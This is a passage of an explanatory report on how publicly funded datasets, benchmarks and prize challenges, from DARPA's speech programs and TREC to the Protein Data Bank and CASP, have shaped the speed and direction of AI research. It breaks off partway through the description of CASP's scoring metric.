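# How state-funded datasets and challenge programs steer the direction of AI capabilities

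## What datasets, benchmarks and challenges are, and who pays for them

Most AI systems today learn from examples. A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with transcripts, and an image classifier learns from pictures that people have labelled. Somebody has to pick the task, gather the examples and test the finished system. Since the mid-1980s, public agencies have paid for much of that work, particularly in the United States. They fund datasets, organise tests in which many research groups attempt the same problem, and offer prizes. This may lead to abilities that nobody would otherwise have built, or bring them about sooner, and it may attract researchers whom the agencies never paid. That possibility interests people who want protective AI abilities to arrive before others.

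### A small example: handwritten digits

MNIST is a dataset for training and testing programs that identify the digit, from 0 to 9, in a small grey picture. Burges, Cortes and LeCun introduced it in 1998. They built it from images that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, had collected. The usual version has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing (Hardt and Recht, 2021, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*).

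The 60,000 images are the training data. Each comes with its correct answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system until its own answers mostly match. The 10,000 others are the test data, which serve only for scoring. The metric is the rule that turns the system's answers into a score, in this case the share of test images it gets wrong:

$$\text{test error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq y_i]$$

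Here $f(x_i)$ is the system's answer for image $i$, $y_i$ is the correct digit, $n$ is the number of test images, and the bracketed term is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A benchmark is a task, a dataset and a metric that many researchers use to compare systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, add a fourth component, the leaderboard, which is a public ranking of systems by score. LeCun kept one for MNIST on his personal website. A few of its entries from February 1999 show what such a ranking looks like.

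| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier (a weighted sum of pixels) | 12.0% |
| Nearest neighbours (find the most similar stored images) | 5.0% |
| Small neural network, 300 hidden units | 4.7% |
| LeNet-5 (a neural network designed for images), with distorted extra examples | 0.8% |
| Boosted LeNet-4 (several such networks combined), with distorted extra examples | 0.7% |

Current methods get about 99.87% of the test images right. The benchmark is saturated, meaning scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate one good system from another.

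The test images must stay separate because a system could memorise all 60,000 training images and still fail on new handwritten digits. Researchers want to know the error on new cases, which the test score only estimates. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for a sound estimate. The test data must be independent of the system, they must be independent draws from a single population of cases, and there must be enough of them. With 10,000 test images and an error near 0.7%, the sampling error is just under a tenth of a percentage point, roughly as large as the gap between the two best entries in the table.

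Test data can easily lose its independence. Test items may end up in the training data. This is called contamination, and it inflates the score. Developers can also test repeatedly and keep whatever change raises the score, which a 1973 textbook by Duda and Hart called "training on the testing data". Popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations, according to Hardt and Recht. The strictest remedy is sequestered test data, which the evaluator keeps and developers never see.

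Benchmark results also depend on whose data is collected. In the NIST collection from which MNIST was made, about two thousand Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and five hundred high school students wrote the test digits. A system could do badly there because teenagers write differently from clerks. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups before splitting them again. This made the benchmark a fairer test of learning methods but a less demanding test of whether a system can handle unfamiliar handwriting.

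### The agencies and their roles

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds speculative research for the US military. It has no laboratories and says that outside organisations carry out all of its work (DARPA, 2020). Its program managers, who typically stay about four years, identify a problem, define a program around it and oversee the funded teams. Projects usually run for four to six years and have well-defined metrics, according to *The DARPA Model*.

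The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does a similar job for the US intelligence agencies. It hands its results to those agencies and does not deploy technology itself (IARPA, *About Us*). Its program managers set the goals, milestones and test criteria (IARPA, *Our Program Managers*). In a talk covered in Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017), Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said that testing took a fourth of the budget and that the agency spent most of its time on evaluations by independent third parties.

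NIST is often that third party. It began evaluating automated fingerprint systems in the late 1960s and has since run hundreds of evaluations covering thousands of systems, according to NIST's *AI Test, Evaluation, Validation and Verification (TEVV)*. IARPA's MATERIAL program, which ran from 2018 to 2021, shows the usual division of labour. IARPA wanted systems that take a query in English, find relevant speech or text in a language with little available data, and summarise it in English. NIST designed and conducted the performance tests, according to its *Past Projects*.

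The Linguistic Data Consortium, at the University of Pennsylvania, was started with government money but is not a government body. In the early 1990s even the largest companies could not easily afford enough recorded and transcribed language for their research, and universities risked dropping out of the field. According to *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022), DARPA responded in 1992 with a seed grant for an organisation that would distribute language data to everyone. The grant required the consortium to become self-supporting. Members pay an annual fee and receive the datasets released that year. By 2022 the catalogue held more than 900 datasets in 107 languages and language varieties.

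A single test can involve all of these bodies. Since 2002 the consortium has supplied texts and reference translations for NIST's evaluations of machine translation, and it developed part of that material under DARPA-funded programs, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *NIST Evaluations*.

### Four parts of the instrument

A sponsor can influence AI in this way through the choice of task, the supply of data, the scoring and the reward.

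The choice of task determines what counts as progress. Matheny told the 2017 audience that IARPA chose what to fund based on its impact on national intelligence, "not economic impact". A company choosing its own tasks would probably not have started with obscure languages.

Supplying data lowers the cost of working on a task, but the data also reflects the supplier's choices. TIMIT, a dataset created under a DARPA speech program that began in 1986, contains recordings of 630 people each reading ten sentences aloud. Most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments, 70% were men, and the documentation lists 578 as white. Hardt and Recht note that early speech recognisers performed unequally across demographic groups. A supplier can also unintentionally favour one competitor. Cieri and colleagues explain that when the Linguistic Data Consortium provided test data for DARPA programs, its staff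 had to be careful about using any competitor's software for a first pass at the labelling, because this could bias the data in that competitor's favour.

Scoring gives the sponsor and everyone else a reason to believe the results, provided the scorer has no stake in who wins. The reward for a good score may be a new or renewed contract, prize money, or just a high place on a leaderboard. IARPA reviewed its contracts every six months to decide whether to continue funding, and by 2017 it was also running tournaments with prizes from $10,000 to $1 million.

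Sponsors often use only some of the four. For MNIST, a public agency supplied only the raw images. Researchers chose the task, one of them kept the ranking, and the reward was reputation. NIST has launched a program that scores AI models on blind datasets (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*). There, the agency scores systems that others built for their own reasons. In September 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security chose a task and attached a prize to it, inviting algorithms that detect and identify biological threats (Camden, 2026, *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection*). DARPA's speech and language programs combined the parts in what is now called the common task method. The sponsor fixes the task, data and metric, and a neutral body scores all participants.

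### Speed, direction and method

A public program can speed up AI progress overall, for example by providing cheap shared data, which helps any group that was short of data, whatever it was working on. A program can also change the direction of progress, as MATERIAL aimed to do, by leading researchers to build one ability when they would otherwise have built another, or none. Or it can change the method researchers use to pursue an ability they already wanted. Freiesleben and Zezulka credit DARPA's adoption of common tasks in the late 1980s with helping to move the field from symbolic AI, which relies on hand-written rules and logic, toward machine learning. Common tasks favour methods that learn from data because they supply free training data and score systems on unseen cases.

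"Steering" here means a change of direction or method rather than a general speed-up. In practice the two overlap. The image networks on the 1999 leaderboard were useful for much more than digits, and a method that wins a narrow contest can speed up work the sponsor never had in mind. An agency that sets out to steer may end up accelerating everything, which is a serious problem if it meant to help one ability overtake another.

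### Why additionality is hard to establish

Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened, or not so soon, without the public program. Agencies seldom measure it. IARPA credits its language research with more than 650 publications, and Matheny said that Congress liked to hear about numbers of contracts, publications and technology transfers. Those figures show that people did the work, but not whether someone else would have done it anyway. Matheny said that where industry would lag without public investment is a "huge question" for every funding agency.

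In 1959, Bill Highleyman and a colleague at the corporate laboratory Bell Labs made what Hardt and Recht call the first machine learning benchmark. It contained 1,800 letters and digits from 50 writers, stored on punch cards. Another researcher, Woody Bledsoe, trained a system on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10, perhaps the first time anyone had split data this way. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began sharing a collection of datasets that became one of the most widely used in the field. Hardt and Recht trace neither the Bell Labs benchmark nor Aha's collection to a DARPA program, so the idea of benchmarks did not need DARPA.

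DARPA may have led the field to adopt benchmarks. Highleyman mailed out perhaps fewer than twenty copies of his dataset and had left the field by 1963, and benchmarks became common only in the late 1980s, after DARPA had taken them up. But Aha's collection also spread in the late 1980s, and the timing fits nearly as well with the explanation that cheaper computers and data would have changed the field's habits anyway.

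The effect of public datasets is hard to measure, partly because they go to everyone, which leaves no comparison group, and partly because sponsors prefer problems that look solvable. Matheny thought IARPA's 70% success rate was too high and would have liked 50%, because so many successes suggested that the agency was picking easy problems. Others might soon have solved those problems anyway. Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that several inventors arrive at some technologies at about the same time, once the preconditions are in place, while other technologies are known but go unused for a long time until somebody invests. Public money adds little in the first case, but in the second it could bring the technology forward by decades. Sandberg also observes that academic research follows funding readily, "perhaps too readily", so funding displaces whatever those researchers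 would have worked on instead, a loss that is hard to see.

### Differential technology development

Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* argues that bans on a commercially attractive technology will be evaded, and that for some technologies a single breach could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order, so Bostrom argued that they should try to delay the dangerous ones and bring the helpful ones forward, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. For biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons. Bostrom added that advances that help attack and defence equally are, as a rule, neutral for security, a qualification that matters a good deal for AI.

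Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea into an approach to innovation policy in *Differential technology development* (2022). They focused on the relative timing of technologies and named government research funding as one place to apply the approach, which the journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames. They proposed advancing three kinds of protective technology, and Sandberg, a co-author, gives examples. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does to a power plant. Defensive technologies limit the damage without changing the risky technology. Substitutes, such as solar power in place of coal, provide the same benefit at less risk.

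Relative timing matters because speeding up a danger and its defence together can leave the danger first. Suppose a dangerous ability is five years away and the defence against it is six. If a program cuts both waits by a fifth, they fall to 4 and 4.8 years, and the danger still comes first. If it instead cuts two years from the wait for the defence alone, the defence arrives in four years, a year before the danger.

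According to Sandbrink and colleagues, the approach requires people to be able to foresee which technologies raise or lower risk and to change their timing. They find that both are sometimes possible. But foresight can fail. Sandberg recalls that Soviet censors in the 1960s saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar and allowed it to be published openly, and that American engineers then used it for the stealth bomber.

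An agency that funds datasets and challenges may be able to choose tasks, data, scoring and rewards so that protective abilities gain more than dangerous ones. The obvious obstacle is dual use, meaning that the same ability can serve both protection and harm. Software that finds security flaws, for example, helps attackers as well as defenders, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats making such abilities favour defence as a largely open problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more pessimistic about defence as a complete strategy, because it would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, but it also asks how governments could speed up defensive technology without building it themselves. Funding prizes and datasets is one possible way to do that.

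Safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026). If so, this affects benchmarks more than most other ways of funding research, because a benchmark needs a metric. An agency that funds whatever it can score would then tend to fund capabilities, even if it would prefer to fund safety.

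## How DARPA and NIST made speech and language research a measured task

DARPA's common task method was a response to lost trust in speech and language research. In the late 1960s, prominent scientists told the US government that its spending on machine translation and speech recognition was producing little, and funding for both fell. When DARPA returned to large-scale speech research in the mid-1980s, it wanted results that outsiders could check.

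### Two attacks and a disputed program

The first criticism came from the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a group of experts advising the government on machine translation. ALPAC (1966) compared machines with human translators and concluded that there were enough human translators to meet demand. It also found that people took longer to read machine translations than human ones and understood less, even after an editor had corrected the machine output. As Cieri and colleagues recount, the committee advised the government to support linguistics as a science without expecting better machine translation in return. It also recommended research on measuring translation quality, similar to the work DARPA took up twenty years later.

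In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) writes that this ended substantial US funding of machine translation for about twenty years, and that an interest in the subject became "almost shameful". Pangeanic, a translation company, thinks the impact has been somewhat exaggerated, because some projects continued, notably at Wayne State University. Both can be right, since a few projects can survive without substantial funding.

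John Pierce of Bell Labs, the committee report's lead author, turned to speech recognition in a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. "Funds have been available. Results have been less glamorous," he wrote in the abstract, which IEEE (2021) reproduced. He thought general-purpose speech recognition was far away and suggested that researchers ask what they could expect to accomplish. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, quote his harsher remark that people in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". Pierce also doubted that anyone needed the technology, given how well keyboards and punch cards worked. He was wrong about the need, but his complaint about evidence was harder to answer.

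Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, started the Speech Understanding Research program in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people.

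According to the National Research Council, Roberts committed $3 million a year to the program for five years, and the contractors demonstrated their systems at the end. HARPY, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had worked out the details of the testing at the start, and an argument broke out over how the tests had been run. Some researchers and DARPA managers decided that the program had missed its objectives. DARPA dropped the five-year sequel that Roberts had intended, and its speech funding stopped for about ten years. Some other accounts differ from the Council's, describing the program as a failure that DARPA cut off after three years.

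So it is unclear whether the technology failed. What DARPA clearly lacked was an agreed test that could have settled the question.

### Charles Wayne's design

DARPA resumed funding speech research in 1984 as part of its Strategic Computing Program, and started a dedicated speech recognition program around 1986. Its manager, Charles Wayne, built it around evaluation. *Emerging trends* (Church, 2017), a tribute to Wayne, argues that DARPA could not have funded any other sort of program at the time. David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards, later renamed NIST, had published on how to assess speech recognisers in 1985, and he wrote the procedures for the first test, in March 1987. Those procedures show how the method worked in practice and which parts were still rough.

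The sponsor and the researchers first negotiated the task. Draft procedures circulated from December 1985, and *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) describes visits and discussions with Carnegie Mellon, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the companies BBN, Dragon Systems and Texas Instruments. They settled on Resource Management, a task in which people read aloud sentences about naval matters, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. They also negotiated spelling rules, because without them two laboratories could get different scores from the same output. "Hong Kong" counted as one word, "Bering Strait" as two and the year 1987 as three.

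BBN then wrote 2,200 sentences for a shared dataset, and Texas Instruments recorded speakers reading them. About half of the recordings were for training and the rest for testing.

The bureau then chose the test items and held them back until shortly before the test. Carnegie Mellon and BBN received theirs in the last week of February for a meeting in March. The original plan called for 1,200 test recordings for systems meant to understand any speaker, but processing them would have taken too long, so the participants agreed on 100. Ten people read ten sentences each, 836 words in total. If errors were independent, a system with a 10% error rate would have a sampling error of about one percentage point on a test that small. But errors cluster by speaker, so the true uncertainty was larger.

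Pallett also explored live testing, in which people read sentences to the systems on site. The systems processed three to five sentences in half an hour.

Scoring, the last step, was the weakest part of the method in 1987. Contractors could use their own scoring software as long as they followed common rules, and the bureau received the results afterwards for detailed analysis. Once the method had settled, NIST published the scoring software at the start of a program and did the official scoring itself. Teams could compute their own scores at any time but could not choose which score to report.

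The separation of training and test data was also imperfect. The contractors had the text of all 2,200 sentences, including those in the test, and some had fitted their systems' grammars to that list, which would now be called contamination. The rules prohibited tuning a system by repeatedly running it on the test items, but allowed repeated runs to compare methods. Pallett acknowledged that such extensive reuse amounted to training on the test material and limited the material's future value.

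Finally, according to Cieri and colleagues, the funded teams had to describe their innovations, and how much each had changed the score, at a workshop at the end of each cycle. The other teams could then copy whatever had worked. A company would be unlikely to share this information with its competitors by choice, so this requirement may be the part of the design that depended most on a public sponsor.

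### Word error rate

The main metric in these tests was the word error rate. The scorer lines up the system's output with a correct transcript and counts the wrong words (substitutions), missing words (deletions), and extra words (insertions).

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and $N$ is the number of words the speaker said. If a system makes 6 substitutions, 3 deletions and 1 insertion in 100 spoken words, its word error rate is $(6+3+1)/100 = 10\%$.

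The same system got 91 of the 100 words right, so it would score 91% on the percentage of correct words, a measure that ignores insertions. In March 1987 that percentage was the only word-level figure that teams had to report, and the breakdown into three kinds of error was optional. A system that added extra words throughout its output would have lost nothing on the required word-level figure, although it would have done badly on the separate count of fully correct sentences. The word error rate includes insertions, so it can exceed 100%.

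Word error rate counts all words equally, so missing "the" raises the rate as much as missing the name of a ship. How much this matters depends on the use. *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, NIST's account of its tests in the 1990s, describes an experiment in which search engines looked for relevant stories in about 100 hours of news broadcasts. On a scale where 1 is best, the University of Massachusetts search engine scored 0.567 with perfect transcripts and 0.508 with a speech recogniser's output. Search quality fell only slowly as recognition errors rose, and it was more closely related to errors in names than to the ordinary word error rate. A sponsor who pushed only for a lower word error rate would have paid partly for improvements that people searching the broadcasts hardly needed.

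### Harder tasks as scores improved

DARPA's managers generally moved to a harder task once researchers had made substantial progress on the current one. The table lists the main speech collections, or corpora, that they used.

| Corpus | What the speakers did | Purpose or added difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | Read short sentences | Basic research on speech sounds, with many speakers |
| Resource Management | Read artificial sentences on naval matters | A military application, about 1,000 words |
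| ATIS | Asked for airline travel information in their own words | Natural grammar and an open vocabulary |
| Wall Street Journal | Mostly read newspaper text aloud | Tests with 5,000 words and with no limit |
| Switchboard | Talked to each other by telephone | Casual conversation |
| Broadcast News | Spoke on radio and television | Background noise, music and changing microphones |

In *CSR Corpus Development*, Doddington explains the move away from the Resource Management corpus after five years. Researchers had made their first serious advances towards recognising speech from any speaker, and this made its limitations "painfully obvious". The language was artificial, the speakers were reading, and a system could do well without understanding anything. ATIS fixed those faults but cost too much to collect in the quantities researchers wanted.

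To limit costs, the committee that designed the Wall Street Journal corpus used read speech for most of the training data and planned to use spontaneous speech for most of the test data. When speakers read a prepared text, that text can serve as the transcript, whereas spontaneous speech has to be transcribed by hand. The committee chose the *Journal* partly because a 50-million-word collection of its text already existed. It settled some disagreements by compromise. Some members wanted speakers to say "comma" and "period" aloud, as people do when dictating, and others thought this was artificial, so half of the corpus has spoken punctuation.

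The committee's members could not agree on the rules of the test. Some wanted teams to be free to train on any data, since more data was an obvious way to improve. Others wanted everyone to use the same training data, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a team had a better method or just more data. The committee recommended several alternatives. The dispute has never really gone away, because sponsors need different rules depending on whether they want the best system or want to find the best method.

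Error rates fell on each task but started high again on the next, so comparing them across tasks is of little use. For this reason, *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, a chart based on NIST's results, shows read, spontaneous, conversational and broadcast speech separately. The lowest error rate on broadcast speech fell from 27% in a 1995 pilot study, which used a business program on public radio, to 13.5% by 1998 on a broader selection of news. According to *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), several companies eventually reported error rates on Switchboard within the range at which human transcribers disagree with each other. Church and Hestness do not conclude that the machines were as good as people, because machines also make mistakes no person would make.

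The 1998 broadcast test also shows how a sponsor can change what researchers build by changing the rules. The most accurate system, from IBM, needed about 2,000 times as long as the recording itself, or about 250 days of computing for the three hours of test material. A contest judged on accuracy alone gave researchers no reason to give up accuracy for speed, so NIST offered a second contest for systems that took less than ten times as long as the recording. The winner, a collaboration between Cambridge University and a company, was about 200 times faster than IBM's system and had an error rate of 16.1%, which was 2.6 percentage points higher.

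### Why the method changed research

Funders could now see progress without trusting the researchers' descriptions of it. Orr and Kang interpret the common task method mainly as a way to repair the relationship between funders and researchers. Program managers had a number to show their superiors, and researchers had a target they could meet to keep their funding. This directly answered Pierce's complaint that the field promised much and could not show what it had delivered.

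Researchers also changed how they worked between the official tests. With training data and a scoring program, a laboratory could change its system slightly, test it on recordings it had set aside, and know the result the same day. Some teams did this every hour, according to Orr and Kang. Small improvements that no one would have noticed in a demonstration could add up over several years.

The National Research Council found that every participant rapidly adopted the most successful techniques, and that these soon reached products. Outsiders also joined, including AT&T, Cambridge University and LIMSI, a French laboratory. In the 1998 broadcast test, the differences between the systems from IBM, LIMSI and Cambridge were not statistically significant.

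The methods that spread were statistical. Before this, much of the work on language relied on rules that experts wrote by hand. Such rules can establish that a sentence is permissible, but real speech is ambiguous, and a listener often has several permissible sentences to choose from. A statistical recogniser chooses the word sequence $W$ that is most probable given the sound $A$:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_{W} \; P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

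The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. Developers usually estimated it with a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unobserved states, each producing a short stretch of sound. The second factor is the probability of the words themselves. A simple way to estimate it is to count how often each word follows another in a large body of text, which gives

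$$P(W) \approx \prod_{i} P(w_i \mid w_{i-1}).$$

The phrases "two ships" and "too ships" sound identical, so the first factor cannot separate them. But "ships" follows "two" far more often than it follows "too", so the second factor gives the right answer without anyone writing a rule about numbers and plural nouns.

A shared corpus supplies the examples used to estimate the probabilities. It also contains thousands of ambiguous cases that the researchers did not pick, and every wrong choice worsens the score. Someone demonstrating a rule-based system could select sentences that the rules covered, but could no longer do so in a common test. Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, credits language research with a central role in AI's wider move to machine learning, and considers the communities that formed around common tasks a critical part of it.

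### TREC and the researchers whom DARPA did not pay

The method soon moved beyond speech. Search researchers had been sharing test collections since the 1960s, when Cyril Cleverdon built one from 1,400 abstracts of aerospace articles. Because collecting and labelling text was expensive, these collections still held at most about 10,000 documents when DARPA asked NIST in 1991 for one of around a million. According to Soboroff's *Shared Data and Community Evaluations*, NIST responded with an open series of workshops, which became the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC).

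People can't read a million documents to decide which ones answer a query, so at TREC each participating system submits its best guesses and human assessors judge only those documents. The usual practice is to count all other documents as irrelevant. This makes it practical to use a huge collection, and it gives NIST a reason to want many different participants, since each may find relevant documents that the others missed. It can also penalise a later system for finding good documents that no earlier system found, a problem that Church and Hestness discuss for this kind of judging in general.

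About forty groups took part in TREC, and DARPA funded four of them. The rest came for the data, to compare results, and to meet others working on the same problem. Soboroff writes that NIST could absorb a cost too high for any single research team and give the benefit to everyone. TREC later added many other tasks, including ones on spam, legal documents, genomics and health misinformation.

This ratio is one of the more encouraging figures in the history of the method for a sponsor who wants to influence a field. It does not measure how much the thirty-six or so unfunded groups changed their plans. Some were presumably already working on search and came to TREC to evaluate their systems. But without TREC, they would have used smaller and probably different collections, so their results would have been harder to compare.

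### What researchers disliked

Some researchers resented the loss of freedom. Orr and Kang quote the complaint that the new regime was like "being in first grade again", because the sponsor told people exactly what to do and then tested them repeatedly. Some government agencies also doubted the method, because they thought measuring would not help if the underlying technology could not work.

The more serious objection was that tying funding to benchmarks had narrowed research. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. Senior researchers remembered an earlier period of "patient money", when DARPA asked for no deliverables or statements of work. Researchers then gave small demonstrations of their systems, hoping people would be amazed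 that a machine could do such things at all. One interviewee said that DARPA had once funded wild ideas that might lead to a breakthrough, and blamed Anthony Tether, who became its director in 2001, for demanding metrics every year. Some interviewees thought that ideas that did not score well at once, including neural networks, had lost out as a result.

Others disagreed sharply. One said that comparing results on benchmarks "really brought people together to exchange ideas", and another thought that measurement had helped the field abandon elegant techniques that performed poorly. Church and Hestness make a similar point about the years before evaluation, when researchers would declare a problem solved at the end of a grant and propose something more ambitious for the next one, until the funders stopped believing them. Reviewers also favoured papers from their own school of thought.

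Wayne's program probably didn't replace long-term funding, either. The National Research Council traces the tightening of DARPA funding to 1969, when Roberts gave AI its own budget line and Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the military to research with a "direct and apparent" military use. By the mid-1980s DARPA had funded hardly any speech research for a decade. If Church is right that no other program could have won approval, the alternative to tests was no DARPA money for speech research. Church, who worked in the field, admired Wayne but has also been one of the sharper critics of what evaluation later became, which makes this judgment more credible.

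### Rival explanations

Statistical speech recognition is older than Wayne's program, so the common task method did not produce it. James and Janet Baker developed it as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon in the early 1970s, under the program that DARPA later judged a failure. According to the National Research Council, their approach relied purely on statistical relationships, while most other researchers were trying to give the machine context and rules of English, and it soon outperformed the competition. Their system, DRAGON, was the predecessor of HARPY. In 1975 the Bakers moved to IBM, one of the few organisations then working on continuous speech with a large vocabulary, and in 1982 they founded Dragon Systems. IBM kept the statistical approach going by investing in this research after DARPA had stopped.

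Computers also became much faster, without which no benchmark could have made dictation practical. At IBM, the Bakers' program took about an hour to decode one sentence from a vocabulary of 1,000 words. In 1997 Dragon Systems sold a program for ordinary personal computers that took continuous dictation with a vocabulary of 23,000 words, and IBM released its own about a month later. Dragon had held DARPA contracts since 1986, but the Bakers timed the product to match improvements in desktop computers.

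Statistical methods need a lot of text, and digital text was also becoming plentiful. DARPA did not have to commission the 50 million words of *Wall Street Journal* text, but someone still had to pay for the speech recordings.

Church and Hestness point out that computer engineers also adopted benchmarks at about the time evaluation took off in language research, founding SPEC, a standard set of tests for comparing processors, in 1988. Their motive was commercial, because buyers faced a confusing choice of machines and wanted comparable figures. Perhaps commercial demand would have brought benchmarks to speech recognition too. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Some of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed thought statistical methods had brought benchmarks into language research, while others thought the field had simply become too large for researchers to judge each other's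 work by reputation.

In the summary of *Human Language Technology* (2020) published by AAAI, an association of AI researchers, Liberman and Wayne credit clear objectives, steady funding and the common task method, along with larger datasets and rapidly increasing computing power. Neither is neutral, since Wayne designed the program and Liberman directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes this kind of data and started with DARPA money. Their account is compatible with the National Research Council's independent history, which also praises the spread of techniques but adds that the approach may have reduced the variety of methods researchers tried.

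DARPA can best claim to have sped up the spread of statistical methods, rather than to have caused their invention. The timing in text research offers some support for this. Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s but standard a decade later, after DARPA and NIST had run public tests for years. Information retrieval doesn't fit this pattern, because the field had used shared tests since the 1960s, well before TREC.

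DARPA's two speech programs also allow a rough comparison, since Carnegie Mellon, BBN, SRI and MIT took part in both. The first ended in an argument about the tests, and DARPA withdrew. In the second, both sides accepted the test rules beforehand, and DARPA kept funding speech research well into the late 1990s. Better computers and a decade of work at IBM explain much of the improvement in the systems, but they do not explain why DARPA could now recognise an improvement, which it had been unable to do with HARPY.

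## Public protein data, the CASP contest and AlphaFold

In 2020 Alphabet's AI company DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a blind test of protein structure prediction. Most of the system's predictions were about as accurate as laboratory experiments. It had learned from a public archive that scientists had been filling since 1971, and the US government helped pay for both the archive and the test. This is probably the clearest case of public data and a public test coming before a beneficial AI ability. But unlike the managers of DARPA's speech program, the archive's founders were not trying to produce an AI system.

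A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it can do. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from a gene. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years for a single protein, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), DeepMind's own account of AlphaFold. For half a century, researchers had tried to compute the shape from the sequence instead.

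### The Protein Data Bank

In the 1960s, scientists who wanted to share protein structures had to mail boxes of punched cards or magnetic tapes. *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource* describes how the crystallographer Walter Hamilton offered at a 1971 conference to host a shared collection at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. He flew to Cambridge immediately afterwards to recruit a British partner, and the Protein Data Bank opened that October with seven structures.

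An entry contains the three-dimensional coordinates of a molecule's atoms, the experimental data behind them and details of the experiment. Curators check each entry against agreed standards and issue a validation report. For machine learning, each entry is a carefully labelled example, with the amino acid sequence as the input and the coordinates as the correct output.

US federal agencies have funded the Protein Data Bank continuously since 1971, according to *Announcing the launch of Protein Data Bank China as an Associate Member*. Since 1999 the money has come from the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy, according to *RCSB Protein Data Bank*. Centres in the United States, Europe and Japan have run the archive jointly since 2003, each with funding from its own region.

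A laboratory that has spent years on one structure may prefer to keep the coordinates and publish more papers from them. Voluntary sharing would therefore have left gaps, and other scientists could not have checked a published structure without its data. According to *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments*, depositing the data became a condition of publication only after the research community took action, and journals and grant agencies now enforce that condition.

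The archive held about 140,000 structures when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, according to TBPN Digest's (2025) summary of a talk by DeepMind's John Jumper. Jumper and colleagues count about 100,000 different proteins with known structures, compared with billions of known protein sequences.

*PDBe and PDBe‐KB*, a paper from the archive's European centre, cites an estimate of about $19 billion for reproducing all the structures. The archive holds roughly 200,000, so that is about $95,000 each. The archive's operators have an interest in a high figure, but even a much lower one would far exceed the cost of running the archive, which *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments* puts at about $5 million a year. Nearly all the money went into the experiments, which funders paid for because they wanted to understand particular proteins. Turning the results into training data cost very little extra.

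### How CASP works

In the early 1990s, several groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures, but their methods did poorly in real use. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) explains that some of the successes may have been "postdiction", meaning the researchers already knew the answer. In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and others organised a blind test to find out how good the methods were. This test, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), has taken place every two years since.

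The organisers ask experimental laboratories for structures they have solved, or are about to solve, but have not published. Competing teams receive only the amino acid sequences and typically have three weeks to return their predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures without knowing which team made which prediction. Assessors cannot compete in the part of the contest they judge.

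The laboratories must keep their results out of papers, preprints and conference talks until the teams have submitted their predictions. In return, CASP invites the laboratories to co-author papers in a special journal issue. Teams can speak at the conference only if they describe their methods in an abstract. This rule spreads successful techniques, much as DARPA's workshops did.

CASP is a stricter blind test than the first speech tests, in which the contractors already had the text of every test sentence, because some of the answers in CASP do not yet exist when the teams start work. But the organisers depend on whatever structures experimenters happen to be finishing. They collected 1,300 targets in the first sixteen rounds, or about 80 per round, which is a small number by machine learning standards.

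CASP's main metric is the global distance test, or GDT. The scorer lays the predicted structure over the real one and measures how far each residue (an amino acid in the chain) is from its true position, using one particular carbon atom as the reference point. The score is the mean of four percentages:

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

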